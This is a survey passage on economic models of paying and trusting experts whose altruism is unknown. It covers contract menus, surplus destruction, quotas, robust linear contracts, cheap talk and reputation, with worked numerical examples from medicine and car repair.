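Jack (2005), in *Purchasing health care services from providers with unknown altruism*, studies how to pay doctors when only they know how altruistic they are (β). A higher cost share encourages the doctor to keep costs down, but it also tempts her to save on quality. The best compromise depends on β, which differs between doctors, so no standard rate is likely to be right for everybody. Jack derives the conditions for the best non-linear rule, under which the doctor's share of each extra unit of cost can vary with how much she spends. Sometimes the payer can get the same result by letting the doctor choose from a menu of linear schemes, each with its own fixed fee and constant cost share.

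A menu can reproduce only some payment rules, because a doctor who expects to spend a given amount picks whichever scheme pays most at that amount. If each scheme is drawn as a straight line showing payment against cost, her payment follows the highest line at each cost, and that path never gets flatter as costs rise. A menu can therefore reproduce a rule that reimburses a growing share of each extra unit of cost, but not one that reimburses a shrinking share, such as the rule that reimburses the first 160 of costs in full and nothing after that.

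Getting each doctor to choose the right scheme is harder. In the example, the efficient cost shares are 0.25 for the doctor with β = 0.25 and 0.8 for the doctor with β = 0.8. The payer could offer both shares, with a larger fixed fee for the larger share. The first doctor will take the 0.8 share if the fee is at least 64 higher. The second needs it to be at least 96 higher, because she treats her patients more generously and would bear a share of a larger bill. Any fee high enough for the altruist is therefore high enough for her colleague too. If the extra fee is 80, the two doctors separate, but each chooses the share meant for the other. The less caring doctor takes the 0.8 share and gives her patients 3.6 units, while the altruist takes the 0.25 share and gives hers 9.4.

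When doctors choose from a menu of linear cost-sharing schemes, those who expect low costs take a large cost share and those who expect high costs take a small one. If altruism makes care more expensive, the altruists end up with the small share, although they are the ones who could be trusted with a large one.

A payer might still separate altruistic doctors from others for two reasons. First, a large cost share leads a doctor to economize, which has some value whichever type of doctor accepts it, though the example leaves this out. Second, separation could save the payer money. An altruist gets more satisfaction than her colleague from any contract on offer, so if both have the same outside option and the payer wants to keep both, a single contract leaves the altruist an information rent.

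The payer can recover some of this rent by making the less caring doctor's contract less attractive to the altruist. Suppose both doctors start with a cost share of 0.25. The payer raises the less caring doctor's share to 0.5 and her fee by 35, which leaves her as well off as before. The altruist would be about 10 worse off under this new contract than under her old one, so the payer can cut her fee by about 10 before she would switch to it. The less caring doctor's patients bear much of the burden of this saving, because they get 6 units of care instead of 8.

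How a doctor's outside options vary with her type also matters. Evans (2010), in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility*, studied suppliers whose outside options depend on their private characteristics. The curvature of that relationship determines whether a menu of linear contracts can achieve the best result. Evans does not model altruism, but the same complication could easily arise with doctors. A devoted surgeon may find her work just as satisfying at another hospital, in which case she will not accept lower pay to stay at this one.

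### Menus in practice

Jack's 2001 working paper of the same title used the model to explain how some specialists in Australian hospitals were paid. The published version replaced this example with British fundholding in the 1990s, under which general practitioners could volunteer to hold a budget for buying certain kinds of hospital care for their patients. Weller and Maynard (2004), in *How general practice is funded in the United Kingdom*, describe fundholding as an experiment in containing costs, stimulating competition and moving decisions about resources closer to the patient. The scheme also led to a long argument about equity.

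Fundholding looks like a menu of two contracts. Practices that joined became responsible for more of the cost of their decisions than those that stayed out. That a model can rationalise the scheme does not prove that ministers designed it to sort doctors by altruism, and sorting is not among the aims that Weller and Maynard list. Joining would also have revealed little about a doctor's motives. A practice might volunteer because it cared less about expensive referrals, had healthy patients or was well run. Fundholding practices may also have received more money than the others, which would be reason enough to join.

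*Menu Design for Physician Payment Contracts* (Barash 2024) focuses on the problem that doctors differ in their costs and productivity as well as their altruism. How much a menu of contracts can achieve depends on how widely each trait varies and how the traits are correlated. Barash estimated both for Norwegian general practitioners from how the treatment they provided changed after a sudden increase in what they earned for additional treatment. In his simulations, the best menu of linear contracts produces more welfare than the single contract Norway uses. This is encouraging for the idea of using contracts to separate providers, but the gain comes from sorting doctors on all three traits at once, and no health service has yet tested the menu.

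A menu is also unnecessary when the payer can observe altruism. Bardey, De Donder and Leroux (2026) model doctors who examine a patient and then decide whether to order a more accurate test. Left alone, these doctors examine too little and may test too much. If they are all equally altruistic, or if the payer can see how altruistic each one is, two payments solve the problem. One rewards the proportion of patients treated correctly, and the other is a fixed sum set so that doctors make the right testing decision and stay in the job. When altruism is hidden, separating doctors may not be worth what it costs. In some models, such as those in which the payer must guarantee every provider a minimum profit, a single contract can be better.

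### Experts who resent the buyer's gain

The doctors in these models care too little about their patients, but none wants to harm them. *Credence goods markets, distributional preferences and the role of institutions* (Erharter, 2012) allows the expert to be spiteful as well as altruistic and lets the buyer write the contract. It begins with the case where the buyer knows the expert's β. Her payoff is again her own income plus β times the buyer's benefit net of his payment.

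Take a repair that costs the expert 70 and is worth 170 to the buyer. The surplus is 100, so every amount below is also a percentage of it. The lowest price at which an expert will do the repair is

(70 − β × 170) / (1 − β).

A selfish expert will do the repair for 70. An expert with a β of −0.2 wants 86.7, because she dislikes the buyer's gain and needs an extra 16.7 to compensate, which leaves the buyer with 83.3. An expert with a β of 0.3 will work for 27.1, at a loss of 42.9, and the buyer gains 142.9, more than the repair's total surplus of 100.

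Erharter doubts that last figure, since a business that always makes losses should eventually close. In *Screening experts' distributional preferences*, Erharter (2013) therefore also solves the problem with the requirement that pay at least cover cost. An altruist then works for 70 and the buyer receives the whole surplus. This later paper covers the harder case where the buyer does not know whether the expert is altruistic or spiteful. Liability and verifiability hold throughout.

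The buyer cannot separate altruistic providers from others by offering a high price and a low price. Both types value their own money more than his, so both will choose the high price. An altruist who puts a weight of β = 0.3 on the buyer's money gains 1 and loses only 0.3 when she takes one unit from him. The two types rank contracts alike as long as the contracts only divide the same surplus differently.

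When the buyer loses something that nobody else receives, an altruistic expert is sorry and a spiteful one is pleased. Erharter's buyer therefore offers two contracts and commits to destroying part of his own benefit if the expert chooses the higher-paying one. In Liu's market, the conscientious expert similarly avoided the more profitable price list because it left many problems unrepaired. That waste resulted from the buyers' caution, whereas Erharter's buyer plans it.

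### How much to destroy

If β is 0.3 for the altruist and −0.2 for the other type, the first contract pays 70 and destroys nothing. The altruist makes no profit from it but values the buyer's gain of 100 at 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The spiteful expert must be willing to accept the second contract, so her profit must be at least a fifth of the buyer's gain. The altruist must not prefer it to the first contract, so her profit plus 0.3 times the buyer's gain must be at most 30. Both conditions hold with equality when the buyer gains 60 and the expert makes a profit of 12. These add up to 72 of the 100 available, and the buyer destroys the other 28. After paying the expert 82 and destroying 28, he keeps 60 of the 170 that the repair is worth to him.

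The spiteful expert will not take the first contract, because she would earn nothing and would have to watch him gain 100. In general, if βS is the weight of the spiteful type and βA that of the altruist, the share of the surplus to destroy is

−βS × (1 − βA) / (βA − βS),

which here is 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 28%.

The buyer has two simpler options. He can pool the types by paying every expert 86.7, or offer only 70 and go without a repair when the expert is spiteful. The table compares all three options when λ, here the share of altruists, is 0.75 and the remaining quarter of experts are spiteful.

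| Buyer's offer | His gain from a spiteful expert | His gain from an altruist | His average gain | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7 to everyone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 70 only | 0 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 70, or 82 with 28 destroyed | 60 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

(In places the 2013 text prints the expert's share, 16.7 in this example, as the buyer's gain from a single contract. His price and his results both imply 83.3.)

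Separation gives the buyer the most, but it would not if spiteful experts were more common. Each unit he destroys costs him 0.83 when the expert turns out to be spiteful. It costs less than a full unit because she enjoys his loss and accepts slightly lower pay. When the expert is an altruist, the threat of destruction saves him 0.60, because the contract she might have switched to is now less attractive and he can pay her less. The saving outweighs the cost as long as the share of spiteful experts is below

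(βA − βS) / (1 − βS) = 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.417.

Above that share, the buyer should pay everyone 86.7. The costs and savings per unit destroyed are constant, so he should destroy either 28 or nothing. A buyer who dislikes risk, or who cares about the expert in turn, might choose an amount in between.

If experts could work at a loss, the buyer would offer the altruist 27.1 and deter her from taking the other contract by destroying the whole surplus under it. He would then gain nothing from a spiteful expert, just as if he had turned that expert away. Separation is more useful than exclusion in the main example only because the altruist's pay cannot fall below 70, so the buyer can stop destroying surplus once she is willing to accept 70.

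The choice between separation and exclusion also depends on the buyer's payoff if he gets no repair, which Erharter sets at zero. If that payoff is negative, separation becomes more attractive, because even a spiteful expert then fixes the car. If the buyer has a good alternative, he may prefer to exclude the spiteful expert.

So far the buyer has known which repair he needs. Erharter finds the same threshold when the buyer does not know, and the same share of surplus destroyed for each kind of repair. The buyer has the right repair done and destroys something of his own. This is cheaper than using overtreatment as the waste, for instance by asking a spiteful mechanic to fit an expensive part that the car does not need, because he would have to pay her for the part.

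### Selfish experts do not need separating

The result requires one type with a negative β and another with a positive one. If a selfish expert replaces the spiteful one, so that the weights are 0 and 0.3, and pay must still cover cost, the buyer offers 70 to everyone. The selfish expert accepts because she loses nothing, the altruist accepts gladly, and the buyer gets the whole surplus from both. He does not learn which type repaired his car, but knowing would not have improved his payoff.

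At the other extreme, if neither type is altruistic, the buyer would have to destroy everything under the more spiteful type's contract, and he does at least as well by excluding that type. Erharter shows that, with more than two types, the buyer should divide them into at most two groups, and a mildly altruistic expert may end up in the same group as a spiteful one.

The method's practical value therefore depends on how many experts are spiteful, a category that Erharter defines more broadly than the word suggests. In the contracts above, the buyer always ends up with more than the expert, so an expert who merely dislikes being worse off than her customer behaves like a spiteful one. Such people are not unusual. In a 2009 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter that Erharter cites, 14% of the subjects were averse to inequality, 25% were altruistic, 18% were selfish, and the remaining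 43% behaved selfishly whenever their own money was at stake.

The destruction scheme does poorly with those proportions. Suppose that the altruists have a β of 0.3, the inequality-averse experts behave as if theirs were −0.2, and the other 61% count as selfish. A selfish expert offered 70, or 82 with destruction, takes the 82. Three quarters of experts would then choose the wasteful contract, and the buyer's average gain would be 70. He would get 83.3 by paying everyone 86.7, and about 86 by offering a single price just above 70 and losing the inequality-averse experts. The weights are only illustrative, but the difficulty does not depend on their exact values, because selfish experts do not mind waste that falls on others.

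### Could a buyer commit to the waste?

Erharter assumes that the buyer can bind himself to destroy the 28. Once the repair is finished, however, the expert has already done the work, and the buyer would gain 88 instead of 60 by keeping the money. An altruist who expected him to keep it would choose the contract that pays 82, since she would earn her profit of 12 and he would gain 88. A spiteful expert who expected the same would refuse that contract, because she would accept a profit of 12 only if his gain were held to 60.

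The buyer could give 28 to a third party in advance, to be returned only if the expert chooses the lower pay. But the third party would then profit if she chose the higher pay, and the buyer might arrange to share the money with it. A charity would be a more reliable recipient, but an altruistic expert may also care about the charity, which would give her less reason to avoid the contract that benefits it. Losses from delay and paperwork are harder to recover. A buyer who waited three weeks for the more expensive repair could not get that time back. Real payers impose plenty of delay and paperwork, but usually for other reasons, so it would be rash to treat these practices as examples of Erharter's model.

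Even a buyer who can commit needs to know the two weights precisely. The altruist in the example is exactly indifferent between her two contracts, and Erharter makes the usual assumption that she picks the one meant for her. Destroying 30 instead of 28 would make her strictly prefer it and would reduce the buyer's average gain only from 90 to 89.6. Misjudging her β would reduce his gain far more. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.3, she values the first contract at 20 and the second at 24. Everyone then chooses the second, and the buyer gains 60 from each repair, compared with 83.3 under a single price.

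Erharter concludes that differences in experts' motives matter to a buyer when altruists are common enough, but that under the usual assumptions the buyer can exclude spiteful experts and does not need a complicated pair of contracts. A regulator who wants the largest total surplus should neither exclude experts nor use such a pair. The regulator counts the expert's profit as well as the buyer's gain, so paying experts less would not make up for the value lost through destruction or exclusion. It can offer every expert the contract that the most spiteful one would accept, which here is a price of 86.7. Every repair then takes place, and the regulator does not need to find out which experts would have accepted 70.

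## Contracts that work without learning the provider's motives

Some contracts, like the regulator's single price in Erharter's example, work without revealing anyone's motives. Other economists have looked for such contracts in medicine and elsewhere, and several of their results depend on how much money a caring doctor can afford to lose.

A participation constraint alone would let an altruistic doctor work at a loss. Erharter ruled this out by requiring that pay cover cost. Some models of medical care use a similar minimum-profit constraint, which requires that the doctor's expected income after costs not fall below a fixed level, usually zero. She may lose money on individual patients, but not on average.

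### Two secrets and a quantity limit

In *Optimal Health Care Contracts under Physician Agency*, Choné and Ma (2011) impose this floor on a doctor who privately knows both how much her patient would benefit from care and how much weight she gives that benefit. The payer can observe and limit the quantity of care.

Suppose that the marginal benefit of care is k(10 − q), where q is the number of units the patient has received and k measures his need. Each unit costs 20. The doctor's payoff is

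profit + β × k × (10q − q²/2).

The doctor's weight β and the patient's need k affect her choices only through their product. A doctor with β = 0.5 whose patient has k = 10 therefore responds to any payment scheme in the same way as a doctor with β = 0.25 whose patient has k = 20, since both products are 5. The efficient quantity is 8 units for the first patient and 9 for the second, but the payer cannot get the doctors to reveal which patient needs more. It has to set the quantity by the average need across all doctor-patient pairs with the same product.

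The payer can still try to separate cases with a high product from the rest, but the profit floor makes this expensive. Suppose it approves 8 units for everyone and pays the cost of 160. It would like to allow 8.5 units when the product is at least 5, because the extra half unit costs 10 and is worth 17.5 to those patients. It must pay at least 170 for 8.5 units so that the doctor doesn't make a loss. But then any doctor who cares at all about her patient would order 8.5 units, since she breaks even either way. To stop doctors with a lower product from doing so, the payer must give them a profit of about 4.4 for ordering only 8.

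The extra care produces a net gain of 7.5 for each patient who gets it and costs the payer about 4.4 for each patient who doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if at least 37% of cases qualify. Raising the threshold above 5 would shrink the group that qualifies and increase the payment to everyone outside it. If the group is small enough, the gain can't cover the cost. When the product can take any value in a range, the payer should therefore always pool some of the cases at the top.

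With a participation constraint instead of a profit floor, the altruists would pay for the sorting. The payer could offer 160 for 8 units and 165.6 for 8.5. Doctors with a product of at least 5 would choose 8.5 units and accept a loss of 4.4 for their patients' sake. The others would choose 8, and the payer would not have to pay anyone a bonus for ordering less. Under the usual assumptions about how the product varies, the payer would choose a different quantity for each value of the product.

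Choné and Ma find that pooling is extensive under the profit floor, and they interpret the result as managed care, in which an insurer applies strict approval rules. The insurer turns down a doctor who says her patient needs more than the limit, because a more devoted doctor with a less needy patient would say the same. As a result, some patients who need more care don't get it.

### One contract for every doctor

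A profit floor can also make doctors treat patients efficiently if they choose a treatment plan before learning how ill each patient is. *Health insurance, treatment plan, and delegation to altruistic physician* (Liu and Ma, 2013) studies a doctor who can try a cheap treatment and then, if it fails, a more expensive one. When the expensive treatment costs more relative to its chance of success, the efficient plan is to leave mild cases untreated, use only the cheap treatment in moderate cases, and try the cheap one first in severe cases, followed by the expensive one if it fails. More altruistic doctors (those with a higher β) want to treat milder cases and to use the expensive treatment more often. Liu and Ma offer this as an explanation for differences in practice style, citing a study by Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson that found twice as much variation in caesarean rates within local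 markets as between them.

In Liu and Ma's model, the payer offers every doctor the same contract, designed for the least altruistic doctor. If the lowest level of altruism, β, is 0.1, each doctor bears 10% of the cost of treatment and receives a lump sum equal to 10% of the expected cost of the efficient plan.

Liu and Ma note that their main results also hold when the doctor chooses a quantity of care, a case with easier arithmetic. Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill, with a marginal benefit of 60 − 10q, and half are severely ill, with a marginal benefit of 140 − 10q. At a cost of 20 per unit, the efficient quantities are 4 for the mildly ill and 12 for the severely ill. The lump sum per patient equals the average cost, 160.

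A doctor with β = 0.1 pays 2 for each unit and stops when a tenth of the next unit's benefit has fallen to 2. She provides the efficient quantities and breaks even. A doctor with β = 0.5 would like to give 5.6 and 13.6 units, but her share of the cost would average 19.2 and she would lose 3.2 per patient, which the profit floor rules out. With 16 per patient she can afford an average of 8 units. Because she cares about her patients, she uses them where they do the most good, giving 4 units for a mild case and 12 for a severe one.

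The floor in effect makes money five times as valuable to her, so her 10% share of costs has the same effect as a 50% share. That is the right share for her under Ellis and McGuire's rule that the cost share s should equal β. The same reasoning applies to any doctor with β above 0.1. The payer spends 160 per patient, the cost of efficient care, and doesn't need to know which doctor has which β.

The doctor must settle her plan when she signs the contract. If she decides patient by patient, she does so after receiving the lump sum, which no longer restrains her. A doctor with β = 0.5 knows she would then give 5.6 and 13.6 units and lose money, so she rejects the contract. A promise made after signing wouldn't help, because the floor would no longer influence what she promises.

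Without commitment, a payer who wants to keep both doctors could raise the lump sum to 19.2. The less altruistic doctor would then make a profit of 3.2 per patient, and the altruist would give each patient 1.6 units too many, at a net loss of 12.8.

Liu and Ma solve for a menu of contracts in this case. Every doctor except the most altruistic makes a profit, and treatment is no longer efficient. They conclude that doctors will choose as intended if the cost share divided by β falls as β rises, which allows the share itself to rise. That condition appears too weak. In the example, a share of 0.1 for the doctor with β = 0.1 and 0.4 for the doctor with β = 0.5 would satisfy it. The doctor with β = 0.5 would accept the larger share only if the lump sum were at least 54 higher, but the doctor with β = 0.1 would switch to it for anything above 31 and cut her average care from 8 units to 3. No pair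 of lump sums therefore separates them as intended, and Jack's menus of linear schemes have the same problem. Liu and Ma's broader conclusion, that efficient care cannot be achieved without commitment, does not depend on this condition.

Liu and Ma suggest that insurers help doctors commit by publishing the efficient plan as a guideline and renewing contracts only with doctors whose total cost over a period such as a year stays below a threshold. The threshold would have to allow for differences between practices. A doctor whose patients are sicker than average has a higher efficient cost, and if the insurer ignores this, she must either undertreat them or leave.

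The contract also works only if every doctor cares at least as much as the payer assumes. A doctor with β = 0.05 would give 2 and 10 units and keep 4 per patient. A selfish doctor (β = 0) would treat nobody and keep the whole 16. If β can be zero, the payer can get efficient care from nearly every doctor by setting a very small cost share, but never from a selfish one.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

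A buyer who suspects that experts don't care about him at all can hire one to diagnose the problem and another to treat it. Darby and Karni discussed this remedy, and *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability* (Bester and Ouyang, 2018) works out what it achieves when neither liability nor verifiability holds. In their model, experts are selfish, and the buyer cannot see which treatment he receives, but he can see whether it worked and pay accordingly. Limited liability, in their sense, means he can never make an expert pay him.

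Suppose a cure is worth 125 and a suitable treatment works 80% of the time. The expensive treatment costs the expert 20 and suits both kinds of problem, while the cheap one costs nothing and suits only minor problems. The problem is serious with probability α = 0.4, and the diagnosis is right with probability σ = 0.8.

If one expert does both jobs, the buyer has to pay her at least 34.4 for a cure. Even after a serious diagnosis, there is a 27% chance that the problem is minor and the cheap treatment would suit it, so a lower payment would not induce her to spend the 20 on the expensive one. The buyer must offer the same amount after a minor diagnosis, or she would report whichever diagnosis paid more. She therefore earns 34.4 for many cures that cost her nothing. Her average profit is 16.5, and the buyer's average gain is 66.7.

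When one expert diagnoses and another treats, the first has no reason to lie. The buyer can then pay the treating expert 34.4 for a cure after a serious diagnosis and nothing after a minor one. The treating expert's average profit falls to 3.3, and the buyer's gain rises to 79.9. Bester and Ouyang find that separating diagnosis from treatment always benefits the buyer, because it reduces the profit he must leave to experts.

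The effect on undertreatment is less straightforward. A buyer can also ignore the diagnosis and order the expensive treatment regardless, which makes sense if his problem is probably serious and diagnoses are unreliable. Separation makes this plan cheaper too. From Bester and Ouyang's formulas for the expert's profit, the saving on this plan divided by the saving on following the diagnosis is

(2σ − 1) / [σ(1 − σ)].

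This ratio is above one if the accuracy σ is greater than about 0.618. Separation then makes the buyer more willing to order the expensive treatment regardless of the diagnosis, and undertreatment becomes less likely. At lower accuracy, separation makes him more willing to rely on a poor diagnosis.

For example, suppose that α is 0.54 and σ is only 0.6.

| Buyer's plan | His gain with one expert | His gain with two experts | Total surplus |
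|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment regardless | 54.4 | 61.7 | 80 |
| Follow the diagnosis | 53.8 | 62.5 | 68.2 |

With one expert, the buyer orders the expensive treatment whatever the diagnosis. With two, he follows the diagnosis, and about 22% of buyers have a serious problem but receive the cheap treatment. The buyer gains 8, but total surplus falls by almost 12. But when the problem is probably minor, separation reduces undertreatment, because a buyer who didn't follow the diagnosis would always order the cheap treatment.

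The experts' motives still matter in one respect. The buyer pays the diagnosing expert nothing, whatever she reports, so the contract relies on an indifferent expert choosing to be honest, as under equal mark-ups. An expert who cares about cures but not about the buyer's money will call every problem serious, because the expensive treatment protects the patient if a minor diagnosis is wrong. In the example with σ = 0.8, a minor diagnosis is wrong one time in seven.

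Paying her nothing also works only because diagnosis takes no effort in this model. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, instead assume that diagnosis takes effort and that only the buyer knows whether the treatment worked, but that he can verify which treatment he received. The efficient outcome is always possible if one expert diagnoses and another treats. If the treatment fails, the diagnosing expert receives little, which gives her a reason to be careful, while the treating expert receives enough that the buyer can't save money by falsely reporting a failure.

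### Preparing for the worst case

A payer who has no idea how experts' preferences are distributed can judge each rule by its result with the worst possible agent, which economists call a max-min approach. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) applies this approach to someone who delegates many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. The best rules in the paper's model make every type of agent behave as if she shared the payer's preferences.

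Suppose a surgeon sees ten patients, of whom three typically need an operation, and earns 30 on each operation. With no limit on operations, a selfish surgeon operates on all ten, while an unusually cautious one might operate on only one. If the payer requires exactly three operations, the surgeon's income no longer depends on her decisions, and she can choose only which patients to operate on. She will choose the three neediest if she puts any positive weight β on patients' welfare, whether β is 0.01 or 1. A surgeon with β = 0 has no reason to choose the neediest, and a spiteful one would choose the three who need it least.

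When the agent sees all the cases before deciding, a quota is the best rule as long as she and the payer both want more treatment for needier patients. When she must decide on each case before seeing the next, Frankel shows that a quota is still best, but this requires a stronger assumption about the mathematical form of their preferences. If agents differ only in a constant leaning towards more or less treatment, the payer can allow them more freedom by fixing just the average. A school might similarly let a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0, though this would work badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B.

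The main limitation is that the payer must know in advance how common each kind of case is. If each patient has a 30% chance of needing an operation, a quota of three operations per ten patients will match the number needed only 27% of the time. On average the quota produces about 1.1 unnecessary or missing operations per ten patients, but only about 12 per thousand, so it suits a hospital better than a small practice. Frankel also assumes that the agent cannot refuse the job and that the payer offers no financial incentives. He argues that money would not help in the worst case, because the payer doesn't know how the agent weighs it against her other aims.

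Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers an agent who is known to want money but may have options the payer has never thought of. Suppose the payer gives the agent a third of whatever he produces and knows the agent could earn 400 after costs under this contract. The agent will do something else only if he expects to earn at least that much from it, so his expected pay is at least 400 either way. The payer keeps two thirds, twice the agent's pay, and can therefore expect at least 800.

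Carroll proves that no contract gives the payer a better guarantee than the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output. If the known option produces 1,500 at a cost to the agent of 100, a one-third share leaves him 400 after that cost. The best share is slightly lower, about 26%, and guarantees the payer 825. A flat fee would guarantee nothing, since the agent could accept it and do no work. Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that a payer can usually improve on the best single share by choosing at random between several shares, provided she regards the lottery as protection against the worst case.

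Carroll's contract requires the payer to observe and value the output, which a buyer of a credence good cannot do. A garage owner can see how much money a mechanic brings in, but paying him a share of it gives him a reason to sell unnecessary repairs.

### What the payer has to know instead

None of these contracts requires the payer to know an individual expert's β, as Ellis and McGuire's rule does. Each requires other information.

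| Model | The payer must know | The payer need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Choné and Ma | The quantity and cost of care, and how needs and altruism vary across cases | The need or the β in any one case |
| Liu and Ma | The lowest β, the expected cost of the efficient plan, and the doctor's total costs | How β varies above the lowest |
| Bester and Ouyang | How common serious problems are, the accuracy of diagnosis, treatment costs, and whether treatment worked | Which treatment the expert supplied |
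| Frankel | How common each kind of case is | How strongly the agent leans towards more or less treatment |
| Carroll | The agent's output and at least one thing he could do | Everything else he could do |

A large insurer could estimate costs and the frequency of serious cases from its claims records, but a single patient could not. An insurer would find it harder to estimate the lowest β among doctors, but only an overestimate would harm patients. If it assumes 0.1, the contract still works when every doctor is above 0.2, but if some doctors are at 0.05, their patients get too little care.

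Liu and Ma's single contract also works only if the provider cannot operate below the profit floor. A surgeon with private wealth, or a clinic that can cover its losses from donations, could keep treating patients beyond the efficient level, so the contract would not hold them to the efficient plan. Nor would it hold an AI adviser, which does not need to earn a living.

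## Models of advice and reputation when motives are unknown

An ordinary buyer who hears an expert's recommendation can believe it, pay someone to check it, or leave. He cannot offer the expert a menu of contracts or hold her to a quota. Economists call her recommendation cheap talk if it costs her nothing to make and commits nobody to anything.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey by cheap talk when the listener knows her bias. In effect, she can only tell him which of several ranges the truth lies in.

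Suppose the right share of an investor's savings to put into stocks is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%. His adviser would like him to hold 10 points more than is right. If he believed exact figures, she would add 10 to each, he would learn to subtract 10, and she would then add 20. But she can credibly tell him whether the right share is above or below 30%. He then holds the midpoint of the range she reports, which is 65% or 15%. If the right share is exactly 30%, she would like him to hold 40%, which is halfway between the two, so she does not gain from misreporting. If she would like him to hold at least 25 points more than is right, he can believe nothing she says, and he holds 50% whatever she recommends.

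### Honest until it pays to lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and whom they can judge only by her actions. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. At some point, she may benefit from exploiting that credibility.

Let λ be the client's initial belief that the adviser is on his side, and suppose that he finds out after each visit whether she told the truth. A friendly adviser always does. If a hostile one does so with probability h, his trust after n truthful messages is

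λ / [λ + (1 − λ) × hⁿ].

If a hostile adviser would be truthful 60% of the time, his trust rises from 0.5 to about 0.93 after he checks five messages and finds them all truthful. If a hostile adviser would always be truthful at this stage, he learns nothing about her motives from the five messages, and his trust stays at 0.5.

How often a hostile adviser tells the truth depends on what she expects to gain later. Suppose she can cheat the client only once, because he leaves when he finds out. If cheating would gain her the same amount on every visit, she has no reason to wait, so she cheats at the first opportunity, and a single honest answer shows that an adviser is friendly. If cheating would gain her 10 on each of the first five visits and 500 on the sixth, she tells the truth five times, provided he will still follow her advice on the sixth. A client who tests an adviser on small matters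 before handing over his pension may therefore learn little from the test.

Raising the stakes gradually can work better than one large jump. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses repeated cheap talk in which one party controls the stakes, although in this model the listener, not the adviser, privately knows how far their interests conflict.

### Advisers who lie to avoid looking biased

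Sobel assumes that a friendly adviser tells the truth. Morris (1997) dropped that assumption in a working paper that became *Political Correctness* (2001), and found that even a well-meaning adviser may have a reason to lie. One of his examples is a social scientist who is not racist, but whose honest recommendation on one issue is the same as that of many racists. If she gives it, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore lie now so that her later advice can still help the policy maker.

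A surgeon can also lose trust by recommending an operation, even if it turns out to be necessary. Suppose that 80% of surgeons are conscientious and the others recommend an operation to everyone. A patient needs the operation with probability α = 0.3, and surgeons' diagnoses are right 90% of the time. If conscientious surgeons report their diagnoses honestly, a surgeon who advises against operating proves that she is conscientious. When a surgeon recommends the operation, the patient's belief that she is conscientious falls from 0.80 to 0.78 if the operation turns out to have been necessary, and to 0.29 if it was unnecessary.

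Morris assumes that the listener always learns the truth afterwards. A buyer of a credence good often doesn't, which makes the problem worse. A patient who never finds out whether he needed an operation lowers his trust in a surgeon to 0.58 whenever the surgeon recommends one.

If the present decision matters enough compared with later ones, there is an equilibrium in which the conscientious surgeon tells the truth. If it matters little, no equilibrium conveys any information. She can't just advise every patient against surgery, because biased surgeons would do the same to win trust, and the advice would no longer distinguish the two types. In the published version, which Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets*, the game has two rounds. If both types care much more about the second round, both give the same mix of recommendations in the first, whatever the truth is.

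Small decisions are thus a poor test of advisers' motives, because hostile advisers may behave well in them and conscientious advisers may behave badly.

The result also depends on what kind of bad adviser the listener fears. If he fears one who is honest but incompetent, a competent adviser has a reason to hide only very surprising findings. In Morris's example, an investment adviser who learns that a crazy-sounding scheme is sound may keep quiet, because incompetent advisers hear good things about such schemes more often. If the listener fears a well-informed adviser who disagrees with him but doesn't lean in any particular direction, concern for her reputation encourages a good adviser to tell the truth. That concern discourages honest advice when the feared bias has a predictable direction, and buyers of credence goods usually suspect experts of a predictable bias towards expensive treatment.

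### The honest mechanic who loses her customers

In Morris's model, the listener keeps listening. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) instead considers car owners who can stay away from the mechanic, and shows that this can destroy the market's entire value.

A mechanic serves a long series of customers, each of whom comes once or not at all. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. The customer's payoff is 10 from the right repair, -20 from the wrong one, and zero from staying away. An honest mechanic's payoff is the same as her customer's. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic made in the past, but not whether the cars needed them.

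Suppose customers initially believe with probability λ = 0.9 that the mechanic is honest. If an honest mechanic always makes the right repair, she replaces half of the engines she sees, and a dishonest one replaces them all. Each engine she replaces therefore halves the odds that she is honest.

| Engines replaced in a row | Belief that the mechanic is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
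| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.22 |

A visit to a dishonest mechanic costs a customer 5 on average, so he will come only if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she is honest. After she replaces five engines in a row, no customer comes again. One honest mechanic in 32 will, by chance, replace the engines of all her first five customers.

An honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and a fifth car now needs a new engine. If she replaces it, she and her customer each gain 10, but she never works again. If she does a tune-up instead, they each lose 20. But a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups, so the tune-up proves she is honest, and she can serve every later customer properly. She prefers the useless tune-up if she weights each visit at more than 75% of the one before it. At 90%, for example, her future customers are worth 90 to her, so the tune-up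 gives her 70 in total, compared with 10 for the engine.

The fifth customer can work out that an honest mechanic will give him a tune-up whatever his car needs, and that a dishonest one will give him a new engine. Either way he loses 5 on average, so he stays away however much he trusts the mechanic.

A fourth engine replacement would therefore end her career, so an honest mechanic who has replaced three in a row will refuse to replace a fourth, and the fourth customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though nine in ten such mechanics are honest and every customer would gain if she did her job. Starting from a λ of 0.99 would add only three more steps to the argument.

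The honest mechanic cares about the customer in front of her, but she sacrifices him for the sake of later customers whom she could help if they came. If she cared less about the future, she would replace the fifth engine and accept the consequences, and earlier customers could trust her.

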